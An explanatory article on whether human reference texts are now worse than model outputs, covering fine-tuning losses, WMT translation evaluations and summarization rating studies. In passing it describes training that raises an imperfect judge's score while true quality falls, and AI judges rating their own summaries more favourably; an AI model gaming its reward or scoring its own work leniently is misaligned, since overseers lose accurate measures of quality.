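# When human-written references are worse than model outputs in supervised alignment

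## References, fine-tuning and what "worse" means

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by choosing likely continuations. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the internet and books. It learns a great deal this way but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers teach it to answer requests in post-training. This stage usually begins with training the model to reproduce good answers that people have written to sample requests.

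A reference is a human-written output that researchers treat as correct when training or scoring a model. A reference used for training is also called a demonstration. Supervised alignment means shaping a model's behaviour with human supervision, first through references and then through judgments of the model's outputs. This works most simply when people write better than the model does, which is no longer a safe assumption in translation, summarization and code.

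### Where references come from

A text becomes a reference when dataset builders put it in the answer column, and they have taken these texts from very different sources.

Translation has the most careful procedure. WMT, a yearly conference, runs the main competition in machine translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional agencies translated the test texts following a written brief. Each language pair had a different sponsor, so several agencies did the work, and the organisers warn that quality may therefore vary across languages.

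News summarization relied for years on text that wasn't written for a dataset. CNN/DailyMail, one of the two standard collections, uses the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites ran beside their articles. The other, XSum, uses the introductory sentences of BBC articles. According to *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018), which introduced XSum, the article's author typically wrote this sentence, and a tag in the web page made it easy to extract more than 200,000 of them. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, call this "incidental" supervision. For comparison, they hired six freelance writers and paid them $4 for each summary of about 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes to write.

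Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) needed millions of functions with plain-language descriptions for *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, but expert annotation on that scale was too expensive. They instead used the documentation programmers had written for their functions in public GitHub repositories, keeping only the first paragraph and dropping any shorter than three tokens (words or parts of words). This left about 2 million pairs, which they call a "proxy dataset of lower quality".

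General-purpose assistants learn from paid annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a pretrained model and raises the probability that it gives to the references. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for its reference, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to $y$. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the average over the dataset of

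$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reference is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Suppose a model is translating the French sentence *Il pleut*, and the reference is "It is raining". The model assigns probability 0.5 to "It", 0.8 to "is" and 0.5 to "raining", each given the words before it. The product is 0.2, so the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise these probabilities. When their product reaches 0.8, the loss is about 0.22.

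Nothing in the formula measures quality. If the translator had mistakenly written "It is snowing", training would make the model more likely to produce that sentence. The formula also has no term for other good answers. "Rain is falling" matters only because any probability the model gives it is unavailable to the reference. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, infer that SFT caps a model at the quality of its references, though this claim is contested.

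### Preference pairs, reward models and judges

People can also supervise a model by choosing between outputs. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt and labels the better one. The two outputs and the label form a preference pair. The person doesn't need to be able to write either output. Preference training, which usually comes after SFT, raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones.

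InstructGPT followed that order. Once SFT had produced a first model, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. On these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a model that gives an output a quality score $r(x, y)$. For a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, its loss is

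$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred output scores one point higher, the reward model gives the human label a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

In the last step, the model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of answers with high scores. A penalty kept the model close to a frozen copy of the SFT model, from which this training started. The penalty guards against overoptimization, in which training too hard on an imperfect judge raises its score while true quality falls. Some later methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO)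 is the best known, and contrastive preference optimization is a variant for translation.

The loss for InstructGPT's reward model depends only on differences in reward, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. Any output with a positive score was therefore better than the average human demonstration by the reward model's estimate, and the objective did not cap reward at that level.

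A judge is the person, metric, model or test that decides which of two outputs is better. Human judges are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A verifier is a judge that checks correctness mechanically. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses one verifier that compares the final number in a maths solution with the known answer, and another that runs a generated database query and checks the result.

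Reference-based automatic metrics score an output by comparing it with a human reference. They cannot show whether the output is better than that reference, because the reference matches itself perfectly. Reference-free metrics use only the input and the text being scored, so they can score both the output and the reference.

### Three senses of "worse"

"Human references are worse than model outputs" can mean three things, and writers on the subject slide between them.

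The weakest claim is that one reference is worse than one output. Xu and colleagues give an example from FLORES-200, a respected set of human translations. The source is a Chinese sentence about Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, the CEP. The English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", and they count it as flawed because it leaves out the council's name, which GPT-4 spells out. Even this pair is hard to judge. In GPT-4's version, Martelly is "selected for" the council five times, as in the Chinese sentence. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and presidents do not usually sit on electoral councils. The reference is therefore very probably more accurate, although GPT-4's version is more faithful to the mistaken source.

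A stronger claim is that references are worse on average. Testing it requires a representative sample and a judge, and counting errors in the references is not a substitute. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines three years of WMT campaigns in which annotators marked errors in the human reference as if it were another competing system. In 2023, the English–German reference had at least one marked error in 58.9% of its segments but still ranked first of 13. In 2024, the share for that pair was lower, at 41.9%, yet its two references ranked 6th and 9th of 19. The shares are not strictly comparable because raters, guidelines and texts changed between the years, but the claim depends on the ranks.

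The strongest claim is that the best human work is worse than model outputs, and hardly anyone tests it. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that IBM's chess computer had to face Garry Kasparov, whereas a system on a language benchmark has to beat a vaguely defined "human baseline". On one word-meaning task, that baseline was the average score of annotators who were not lexicographers. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of skill at designing AI experiments, is stricter. At least two recruited experts attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the human score.

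Written references rarely get this treatment. At WMT25, the human translation into Icelandic was the only entry in the top group, 20 points ahead of the best system, while the human translation into Serbian ranked in the fourth group. The Icelandic result rules out all but the weakest claim that references are worse than model outputs for that language pair. The Serbian result doesn't show whether a better translator would have beaten the systems.

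If the best human work is worse on average, then ordinary references are too, and if references are worse on average, some individual reference must be. Neither inference runs backwards. The commonest slip is to read a win rate as an average. Here are invented quality scores for five prompts:

| Prompt | Reference | Model output | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 84 | Model |
| 2 | 78 | 82 | Model |
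| 3 | 90 | 85 | Reference |
| 4 | 88 | 80 | Reference |
| 5 | 84 | 69 | Reference |
| Average | 84 | 80 | |

The model wins 40% of the comparisons and is four points worse on average, because it loses by wider margins than it wins. It could win most of the comparisons and still be worse on average. If its third score were 91 instead of 85, it would win 60% of them, but its average would be 81.2, still below the reference's.

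Xu and colleagues scored translations out of English with KIWI-XXL, a reference-free metric. Their model, ALMA, beat the reference on 42.15% of sentences but had a lower average score (85.62 against 87.85). They also scored translations into English with a second metric, XCOMET. There, ALMA beat the reference more often than GPT-4 did (60.17% against 54.25%), but GPT-4 had the higher average, so win rate and average score can disagree even about which model is stronger.

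A model whose outputs are worse than the references on average can still help improve the training data. Choosing the better text from each row of the table gives an average of 85.6, which is higher than the average of either column. Anyone with a judge that can identify the better text could therefore build a better training set by combining references and outputs. This requires only the weakest claim to be true.

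### Why a reference comes out weak

Haste and low pay are the most obvious possible causes of poor human references. Ye and colleagues deliberately collected hurried references by telling workers to spend one to two minutes on each answer. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, described unmapped woodland instead. More time might not have helped someone who didn't know the term. The evidence on pay is weaker. Declerck and colleagues suspect that a rate of $3.60 an hour lowered the human score on one reading test, but that test used benchmark answers rather than written references. Annotators who earned $23.75 an hour also scored below the best systems on three of six tasks.

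Other references are weak because they were written for a different purpose. The CNN/DailyMail reference for a story about a £140,000 handbag does not mention the maker, Hermes, until its last line. Zhang and colleagues find it incoherent, as one would expect of bullet points joined into a paragraph. In XSum, the usual preprocessing removes the introductory sentence from the article, so any fact stated only there is missing from the input, and a model that imitates the reference learns to make up facts. Programmers write comments for colleagues who can already see the code. Some comments in Husain and colleagues' collection describe an earlier version of the function.

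Sometimes the task is too hard for the writer. The WMT25 organisers chose texts that a difficulty estimator had flagged as hard, and they note that good translations are hard to get even from professionals. Programmers write bugs, and models learn to imitate them. Checking does not always catch the problem. Ye and colleagues cite ChatGPT training data that raters had passed as "flawless" but later work found to contain flaws.

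Some references look weak only because the judge prefers another style. The freelancers whom Zhang and colleagues hired paraphrased freely, and the stretches they copied averaged about 2 words, against 12 for the best model. Raters split evenly between the two overall, but individual raters had steady and opposite tastes, and agreement among them was barely above chance. One rater had also written summaries for the study in the freer style, and still preferred the model's 57% of the time. Neither style is a fault, so a dataset builder who treats such a loss as an error will pay to fix references that don't need fixing.

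### What this means for alignment

References are the first way people show a model what they want. Ouyang and colleagues asked for demonstrations of "desired behavior", and every later step in their procedure started from the model trained on those demonstrations. They acknowledge that the desires were those of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers. A demonstration of how to decline a dangerous request, or how much to tell a worried patient, includes a judgment that no verifier can supply.

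A human-written reference contains its writer's mistakes as well as their good choices, and the SFT loss cannot separate the two. This does little harm while the model is the weaker writer, since most of what it copies is an improvement. Once the model writes better than the people who supply its references, mistakes make up a growing share of what it learns from them, and the references become less useful for training. Ye and colleagues expect human supervision to become less reliable as developers set models harder tasks. Comparisons between outputs may stay useful for longer, because a person can often recognise a good answer without being able to write it, but they also fail once the judge can no longer tell which output is better.

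Machine translation has begun to move away from references that people write unaided. For its 2026 competition, WMT26 (2026) encouraged translators to edit machine output and planned no human references for many language pairs. In the instructions for the companion task on automatic evaluation, WMT26 (2026) described the existing references as machine output that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed.

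## Blind human ratings of translations

The WMT competition comes close to directly testing whether human translations are now worse than machine translations on average. Its annotators score the human reference alongside the systems' translations without knowing which one a person wrote, so labels can't bias them towards people or machines. In 2025, the human translation missed the top group in most language pairs. In 2026, it came first overall, though the selection of languages probably favoured it.

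### How annotators score a translation

WMT uses two protocols and rates most language pairs with error span annotation (ESA). The annotator reads a segment, which in 2025 was typically about 100 words long, highlights every stretch of the translation that contains an error, and grades each error as minor or major. The annotator then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. No formula connects the highlights to the score. Marking the errors first mainly makes the annotator read closely before scoring.

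The other protocol is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the annotator also names the type of each error, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or style, and the score is calculated from the errors. A common weighting gives a minor error 1 penalty point and a major error 5, so a segment with two minor errors and one major error gets 7 points. Under ESA, two annotators who marked the same three errors could give the segment 70 and 85 if they judged the overall effect of the errors differently. In 2025, WMT used MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese and ESA for the other 14 pairs.

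In 2024, ESA replaced a protocol in which annotators scored translations without marking anything. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that ESA separated the systems into 37% more groups than the old protocol with half as many annotations.

WMT reports its results as those groups, or clusters. A difference of half a point between two averages may be due to chance, so the organisers run a significance test on every pair of systems. They sort the systems by average score and draw a line only where every system above it is significantly better than every system below it. The systems between two lines form a cluster.

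Suppose that A, B, C and D average 90, 89, 86 and 80. A is significantly better than C, but A is not significantly better than B, nor B than C. All three are significantly better than D. The rule therefore allows a line only above D, so A, B and C share the winning cluster. If C were a human translation, it would count as a winner even though the best system was significantly better.

The size of a cluster also depends on how many ratings the organisers collect. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) takes a subsample of the 2024 data covering eight systems and groups them with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which pools the scores of two systems, ranks them, and checks whether one system's ranks are higher than chance would explain. The official ESA ratings for the subsample gave only two clusters, one of which held seven of the eight systems. The full data added one more cluster,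 which only set the human reference apart. A place in the winning cluster therefore means that the ratings did not separate a translation from the leaders, which is easy to achieve when there are few ratings.

### The parity claim of 2018

Two features of the current test come from an earlier dispute. In March 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored its translations about as highly as those of professional translators. Within months, two groups of researchers criticized the comparison in detail.

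Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the "Chinese" test articles were originally English articles that translators had put into Chinese for an earlier competition. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text and to keep traces of the language it came from, so it is easier for a machine to translate back. On articles that Chinese journalists had written in Chinese, raters preferred the human translations.

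Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations, either as isolated sentences or as whole documents. The translators had no clear preference on accuracy when they compared sentences, but they preferred the human version when they compared documents. The 2018 machine translation system worked one sentence at a time and often made errors such as changing a company's name between paragraphs or calling a woman introduced earlier "he". Raters who saw only isolated sentences could not notice these errors.

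WMT now guards against both problems, so the 2018 objections do not explain the recent results, though those results may have other flaws. Its source texts were originally written in the source language, and annotators rate each segment in the context of its document. Since 2024 the organisers have also kept paragraphs whole instead of splitting them into sentences.

### Results in 2024 and 2025

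In 2024, the human reference was in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs, but not for translation into Hindi, Ukrainian or Chinese.

Before the competition, Kocmi and colleagues ran the new references through an automatic checker built on GPT-4, and those in Hindi and Russian came out worst. They showed the results to the two translation agencies. The Russian agency improved its work, and its translation later reached the winning cluster. The Hindi agency replied that its translations were flawless, and the annotators put them in the third cluster. Because both agencies had the same warning, their different results are better evidence about commissioning than about what translators can do.

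The organisers took the 2024 result as a sign that their protocol, ESA, worked. Human translations had won in most language pairs, and the organisers knew of a fault in one of the other references. This reasoning assumes that good human translation should win. One cannot rely on that assumption to defend the annotators in one year and then drop it the next, when the same protocol ranks human translations lower.

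The references did worse on the three 2024 language pairs that annotators also rated with MQM. Kim and colleagues found that the human reference ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three in 2024. They conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available. Under ESA, however, the 2024 German and Spanish references were both in the winning cluster.

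Much of the conflict comes from how the two results are stated. Kim and colleagues give ranks, and a reference can rank eighth without being significantly worse than the top system. The Spanish reference ranked eighth of 15, although annotators found an error in only 18.6% of its segments, the lowest share in any of the nine reference sets. The best systems for that language pair were close to flawless, so a few errors were enough to lower the reference by several places.

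The decline is also less abrupt than it looks from the count. The Chinese–English reference had already ranked 12th of 16 in 2023, and the Hebrew–English reference that ranked first that year was probably edited machine output. Three pairs in one year are too few to establish that human references generally no longer rank first, but they are enough to show that we can't assume they do.

The 2025 campaign was larger and harder. Kocmi and colleagues evaluated 60 systems, and human references reached the winning cluster in only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top cluster for 14 of 16 pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the human translation. The average scores show how far the results spread:

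| Translation | Human | Leading machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | +4.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | +3.4 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | −6.3 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | −7.9 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | −12.9 |

Icelandic belongs at the top of this list because its human translation was alone in the winning cluster. Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers and comparatively little training text, which would explain weak machine translations, but Japanese has plenty of text and the human translation won there too. The Russian row could equally reflect a poor human translation or an excellent machine translation. The scores cannot settle this, because different annotators rated each language. An 83 in Estonian may not mean the same as an 83 in Russian, so only differences within a row are very informative.

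The texts were not easy for machines to translate. The organisers applied their difficulty estimator to news, social media and speech, and they took English news from opinion pieces because these use more complex and literary language than plain reporting. The speech texts were automatic transcripts of YouTube clips and contained transcription errors, although participants could also use the recordings.

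In Czech to German, the translators had an advantage because they corrected the transcripts against the videos before translating. The organisers expected the human translation to be more accurate wherever a transcript was unclear, but it still finished nearly eight points behind. Bias against the translators does not explain this result, unless it came from the conditions under which they worked.

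### The 2026 campaign

The organisers' 2026 findings paper, *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, takes its title from two changes in method. In contrastive evaluation, annotators see several translations of the same text together. Dynamic sampling directs their effort during the campaign. WMT (2026) planned the sampling so that people could rate every submission, whereas earlier campaigns had used automatic scores to drop the weakest. For the human entries, some translators worked from scratch and others edited machine output (post-editing).

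Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recomputed the rankings from the ratings the organisers released. They had entered their own system, PseudoRef, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their figures place it only 13th or 20th of 44 entries, depending on the method of averaging. Human translation from scratch came first by either method, and post-editing came eighth or second.

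This ranking doesn't establish that human translators have recovered, because it pools languages and human entries existed for only 6 of the 16 pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied. Those six include English into Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, which human translators had won in 2025, but not English into Chinese or Russian, which they had lost. The machines' averages cover languages that the human average leaves out, so Kanojia and colleagues treat places in the overall table as descriptive only.

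PseudoRef allows a fairer comparison because annotators scored it on segments in common with the human translators and with the strongest machines. For each document, it used an automatic metric to help choose among the outputs of seven models. Human translation from scratch beat it by 5.7 points on 1,363 shared segments (83.7 against 78.0). Six of the strongest systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, beat it by an average of 5.9 points over all 16 pairs. Over the six pairs with a human entry, the systems' lead works out at about 5.3 points when weighted by number of segments.

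In this comparison, people scored about half a point higher than the average strong system. Weighting documents equally, instead of segments, widens their lead to about two and a half points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of segments only partly overlap, and the best of the six systems must have scored at least as high as their average. It suggests that people and the best systems were close in these six pairs, with no clear human lead.

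The method of averaging matters so much because of the spoken documents. Annotators received each spoken document as a single segment, whereas one software document could supply as many as 37. In PseudoRef's ratings, speech made up about 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Averaging by document therefore gives speech more weight, which favors translators who do well on it. Post-editors averaged 83.4 on speech and 79.7 on everything else, which helps explain their jump from eighth place to second.

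Machine translations scored lower when a document came with a video or screenshot, which annotators consulted when judging the translation. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on these documents and 88.6 on those with text alone. On plain text, the human advantage sometimes disappeared. PseudoRef, which was far from the best system, scored the same as translators working from scratch on software text and the same as post-editors on news. Both comparisons have margins of two to three points either way, so a small human lead is still possible.

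Of the two human entries, translations from scratch had 1.22 marked errors per segment, of which 0.30 were major. Post-edited translations had fewer errors (0.81) but slightly more major ones (0.36). This pattern would fit editors fixing minor errors in the machine's text but sometimes missing a serious mistranslation, although the two groups did not translate an identical set of segments. Annotators ranked translation from scratch above post-editing under both methods of averaging, whereas the AI judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked post-editing higher.

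### Noisy raters and hurried translators

Annotators often disagree about the same translation. In 2025 their agreement was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a single rating is very weak evidence. Random disagreement tends to cancel out over hundreds of segments. It still makes clusters larger and hides real differences, but it is unlikely to cause a six-point gap like the one for Chinese.

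Harsh or lenient annotators could produce such a gap if they happened to rate one side more often than the other. Kanojia and colleagues checked for this in the 2026 data. The allocation of raters did not explain the human lead, which was 6.4 points when the same person scored both PseudoRef and the translation from scratch, and 5.3 points when different people scored them.

A preference that most annotators share is a bigger problem, because averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. If they prefer translations that follow the source closely, a translator who restructures sentences will get slightly lower ratings throughout. Blinding doesn't help, because annotators are reacting to the text rather than to who wrote it.

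The results can also change with the rating protocol. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* compares several ways of rating the 2024 systems and finds conflicting rankings, with no clear winner. On accuracy, however, the machines scored above the human reference, which reverses the usual complaint that neural translation read well but got the meaning wrong.

WMT's translators are professionals, but their work does not go through the editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation receives. Tom Kocmi, who leads the competition, told Slator, a news outlet for the translation industry, that the translators struggle with fatigue and time pressure, and that the rules kept them from editing machine output. He called claims of human parity unreliable. A second translator revising the work would presumably have caught some of the errors that lowered the reference's ranking. WMT's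 results are therefore evidence about ordinary agency work.

Ordinary references matter most for training models. If references made as carefully as WMT's rate below machine translations in Russian or Chinese, cheaper ones in the same language are unlikely to do better. In Icelandic, the human translations rate higher, so replacing good ones with the output of a 2025 model would have made the training data worse.

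Neither protocol gives much weight to style. Annotators marking errors can deduct points for an awkward phrase but have no way to record a good one. MQM has a style category, but Kim and colleagues found that annotators almost never rated a style error in a reference as major. ESA's overall score lets annotators reward good writing, but they assign it right after looking for errors. A flat translation with no mistakes can therefore outscore a vivid one with one small mistake. That is appropriate for a software menu but may not be for fiction. The English fiction in the 2025 test consisted of two chapters of one amateur story, and its category proved the easiest to translate.

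## Blind human ratings of summaries

Blind raters have sometimes preferred model summaries and sometimes human ones, depending largely on which human text was used for comparison. In 2023, raters preferred model summaries to the references in the standard news collections, but were evenly split between the best model's summaries and those written by paid freelancers. In 2026, raters usually preferred the references for long, mostly specialist documents to summaries from much stronger models.

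### Highlights and opening sentences

Journalists wrote the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail and XSum for people reading a web page. A highlight beside a CNN story, for example, can leave out what readers already know from the headline. These texts work on the page, but they are poor summaries when a dataset presents them without the rest of it.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured how often XSum's references go beyond their articles. They drew 500 articles at random and showed trained annotators each article with a summary, either the BBC's own sentence or the output of one of four models. Three annotators marked every part of each summary that the article did not support. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word in common.

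In 73.1% of the references, the journalist had included something that the article didn't contain. Only 7.4% misrepresented something that it did contain. For example, the reference for a story about a candidate for mayor of London correctly dates the election to 2016, which the article never mentions but most readers would want to know.

The audit shows that the references contain unsupported content, but not that this content is false. Maynez and colleagues used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the models' unsupported summaries were true. Even for the best model, over 90% failed, although the test was strict because all three annotators had to confirm a summary. They left the references out of this check as "presumably factual". The models' summaries had unsupported content about as often (73.1% to 79.3%) as the journalists' did. A simple count therefore doesn't distinguish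 the journalists, who presumably knew what they were adding, from the models, whose additions were mostly guesses.

### Ratings from 2023

By 2023 it was no surprise that a model could beat references like these, since a summarizer that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences had beaten its own references in 2020. Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models on 100 articles from each news collection. Three crowd workers rated each summary for faithfulness (yes or no) and for coherence and relevance (1 to 5). One of the strongest models was Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The freelancers' summaries went through the same rating:

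| Articles | Summary | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Reference | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Instruct Davinci | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSum | Reference | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| XSum | Instruct Davinci | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Both | Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |

The references' low scores are consistent with how the datasets were built. CNN/DailyMail's references are joined bullet points, and they lose the most points on coherence. XSum's are opening sentences, which read well but score poorly on faithfulness. The freelancers' scores show that people who set out to write a summary avoid both problems.

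Poor references also made the models worse. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum references in the prompt as examples, the share of Instruct Davinci's summaries that raters called faithful fell from 97% to 77%. For Pegasus, an older model fine-tuned on such references, the share was 57%. Yet Pegasus scored higher than the references on all three measures in both collections. This counts against the view that fine-tuning caps a model at the quality of its references, at least when their faults come from how the dataset was assembled.

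Zhang and colleagues compared Instruct Davinci directly with the freelancers, using summaries of equal length. The model overshot word limits, so they asked it for 25 words to get about 50. They asked six raters which summary they preferred and which contained more facts. They expected the freelancers' summaries to contain more facts, because paraphrasing can fit more into the same space, but the raters chose the freelancers on this question only 51.1% of the time. The raters agreed moderately about the facts (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all about which summary was better (0.07).

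The freelancers had experience with blog posts, landing pages and product descriptions. Matching them is an achievement for a 2022 model, but it doesn't show how the model would have compared with a news editor.

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) ran a smaller study, with 50 new texts for each of five tasks: summarizing single news stories, groups of news stories, dialogue and computer code, and summarizing English news in Chinese. Two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the human references on all five tasks. From this, Pu and colleagues drew a much bolder conclusion, that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024) describes an "existential crisis" among summarization researchers.

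The texts were new, so the models could not have seen them in training, but Pu and colleagues gathered the references the same way the old datasets did. The single-story references came from the Daily Mail's website. For the Chinese references, Google Translate translated those same texts and a linguistics student corrected the results. One dialogue reference is a string of television headlines starting with "Inside Sprawling Factory Fueling the Arsenal Of Ukraine's Defense". A news reference opens with "They found a woman lying on the ground" and doesn't mention the police until its last sentence. The study confirms that models beat scraped references, but it did not test summaries that people wrote on request.

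Pu and colleagues also had annotators count sentences that the source contradicted or did not support. They found 151 in the references and 43 in GPT-4's summaries. Of the 151, 108 came from two tasks, summarizing code and summarizing groups of news stories. For code, 89% of the references' errors were additions, meaning information that was not in the source. Without additions, the references and GPT-4 have five or six errors each. For groups of news stories, the references were less accurate even if additions are not counted, with about 17 errors against 3 for GPT-4.

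Later researchers have sometimes misstated where these references came from. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, cite Pu and colleagues as showing that people preferred model summaries to those of "freelance authors" up to 84% of the time, though no freelancers took part in that study. Their own experiment is better evidence that the standard references are weak. They replaced the references with model-written summaries and measured how closely BertScore, an automatic metric, matched human raters in ranking systems. For relevance on XSum, the correlation rose from 0.22 to as much as 0.66.

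### The 2026 study

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reached the opposite result in June 2026. They used five datasets, most of them with much longer documents than a news story:

| Dataset | Document | Reference | Documents rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novel | Plot synopsis | 300 |
| SciNews | Research paper | News article for general readers | 300 |
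| DiverseSumm | Ten news articles on one event | Questions with answers from the articles | 200 |
| VISTA | Recorded AI conference talk | Abstract of the paper | 300 |
| EurLexSum | EU law, in 24 languages | Official summary | 720 |

The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Three crowd workers saw each document with six summaries in random order, without being told that one was a human reference. They scored every summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality.

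The human reference ranked above the model in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the model. It led every model on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points. These leads are narrow, but they are enough to win most pairings if they are consistent. The reference trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Conciseness made little difference.

These raters agreed far more than those in 2023, with agreement scores between 0.70 and 0.84. Part of this agreement came from selection. Of 787 candidates, Liu and colleagues kept the 167 whose scores on 20 trial documents matched those of experts with doctorates. They reminded raters of the guidelines when agreement dropped and excluded anyone who drifted too far from the others. This screening removes careless raters but also careful ones with different tastes, so the results describe readers who share the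 experts' idea of a good summary.

The job was also very demanding for crowd workers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that the EU laws in its German sample average 13,689 words. Someone who skims a text that long can judge whether a summary reads well, but will struggle to notice a missing provision. Hurried reading is therefore most likely to affect ratings of informativeness and faithfulness, the two dimensions on which the human summaries scored higher. But hurry alone would add noise, and would not obviously favour the human summaries.

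AI judges gave similar results. Liu and colleagues had the same five models score the summaries of all 11,499 documents, excluding each model's scores for its own summaries. The references won 70% to 95% of pairings. Models trained in similar ways may share biases, but those biases would probably favour other models' writing, so the references' lead is informative. However, the judges may have been trained on some of the published references, which could have contributed to that lead.

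Excluding the models' ratings of their own summaries changed the results considerably. The references led Claude Opus 4.6 on faithfulness by 0.49 points without its own ratings and by 0.26 with them. Since it was one of five judges, its ratings must have been about 1.15 points more favorable to its summaries than the average of the other four.

The models used fixed prompts and greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. Liu and colleagues varied both on 120 documents. With the standard prompt, the human text won 71% of comparisons on informativeness and 68% on faithfulness. A one-sentence prompt raised these figures to 75% and 74%. Asking the models to list the main claims before writing lowered them to 66% and 65%. When the models checked and revised their own drafts, the figures were 69% and 64%. More random decoding barely changed the results. Better instructions helped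 the models slightly, but the human text still won most comparisons in every version. In none of these tests did a judge pick the best of many drafts from a model, so the results describe single attempts by models from spring 2026.

The models' summaries could not exceed 1,024 tokens, but this limit is unlikely to explain why they scored lower on informativeness. Liu and colleagues found that the models' summaries were longer than the references, relative to the source, in all 24 languages. The limit could still have mattered in German, because the German references in *MÖVE*'s sample average 818 words and a German word often takes more than one token, so a model aiming for that length could have reached the limit.

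### How human the references were

Some of the references in the 2026 study were written by people with help from language models. For *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) had commercial language models summarize each chapter of a novel. Human experts then picked out the important events and rewrote them as a single synopsis. Wei and colleagues accepted that this might make the synopses less coherent because they wanted to fit more information in the same space. The lower coherence of the CNNSum references was therefore partly a design choice.

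The DiverseSumm references are further from human writing. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), Huang, Laban and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote questions about each news event and extracted the answers from the articles, and people checked the results. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) also describes the dataset as sets of articles with questions. Liu and colleagues nevertheless count it among their five sources of human summaries.

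*What Is That Talk About?* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) introduced VISTA, a dataset that pairs recorded talks with the abstracts of the papers behind them. The abstract writers knew the whole paper, while the models had only the talk, so a better score for the abstract may reflect that extra knowledge rather than better summarizing.

A smaller experiment with new summaries avoids these problems. Liu and colleagues hired 81 crowd workers to write 24 summaries for each of five datasets. The writers followed the same instructions as the models, could look things up, and were not allowed to use AI. In all five datasets, their summaries scored higher than the average model's on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.32 to 0.51 points. The models scored slightly higher on coherence.

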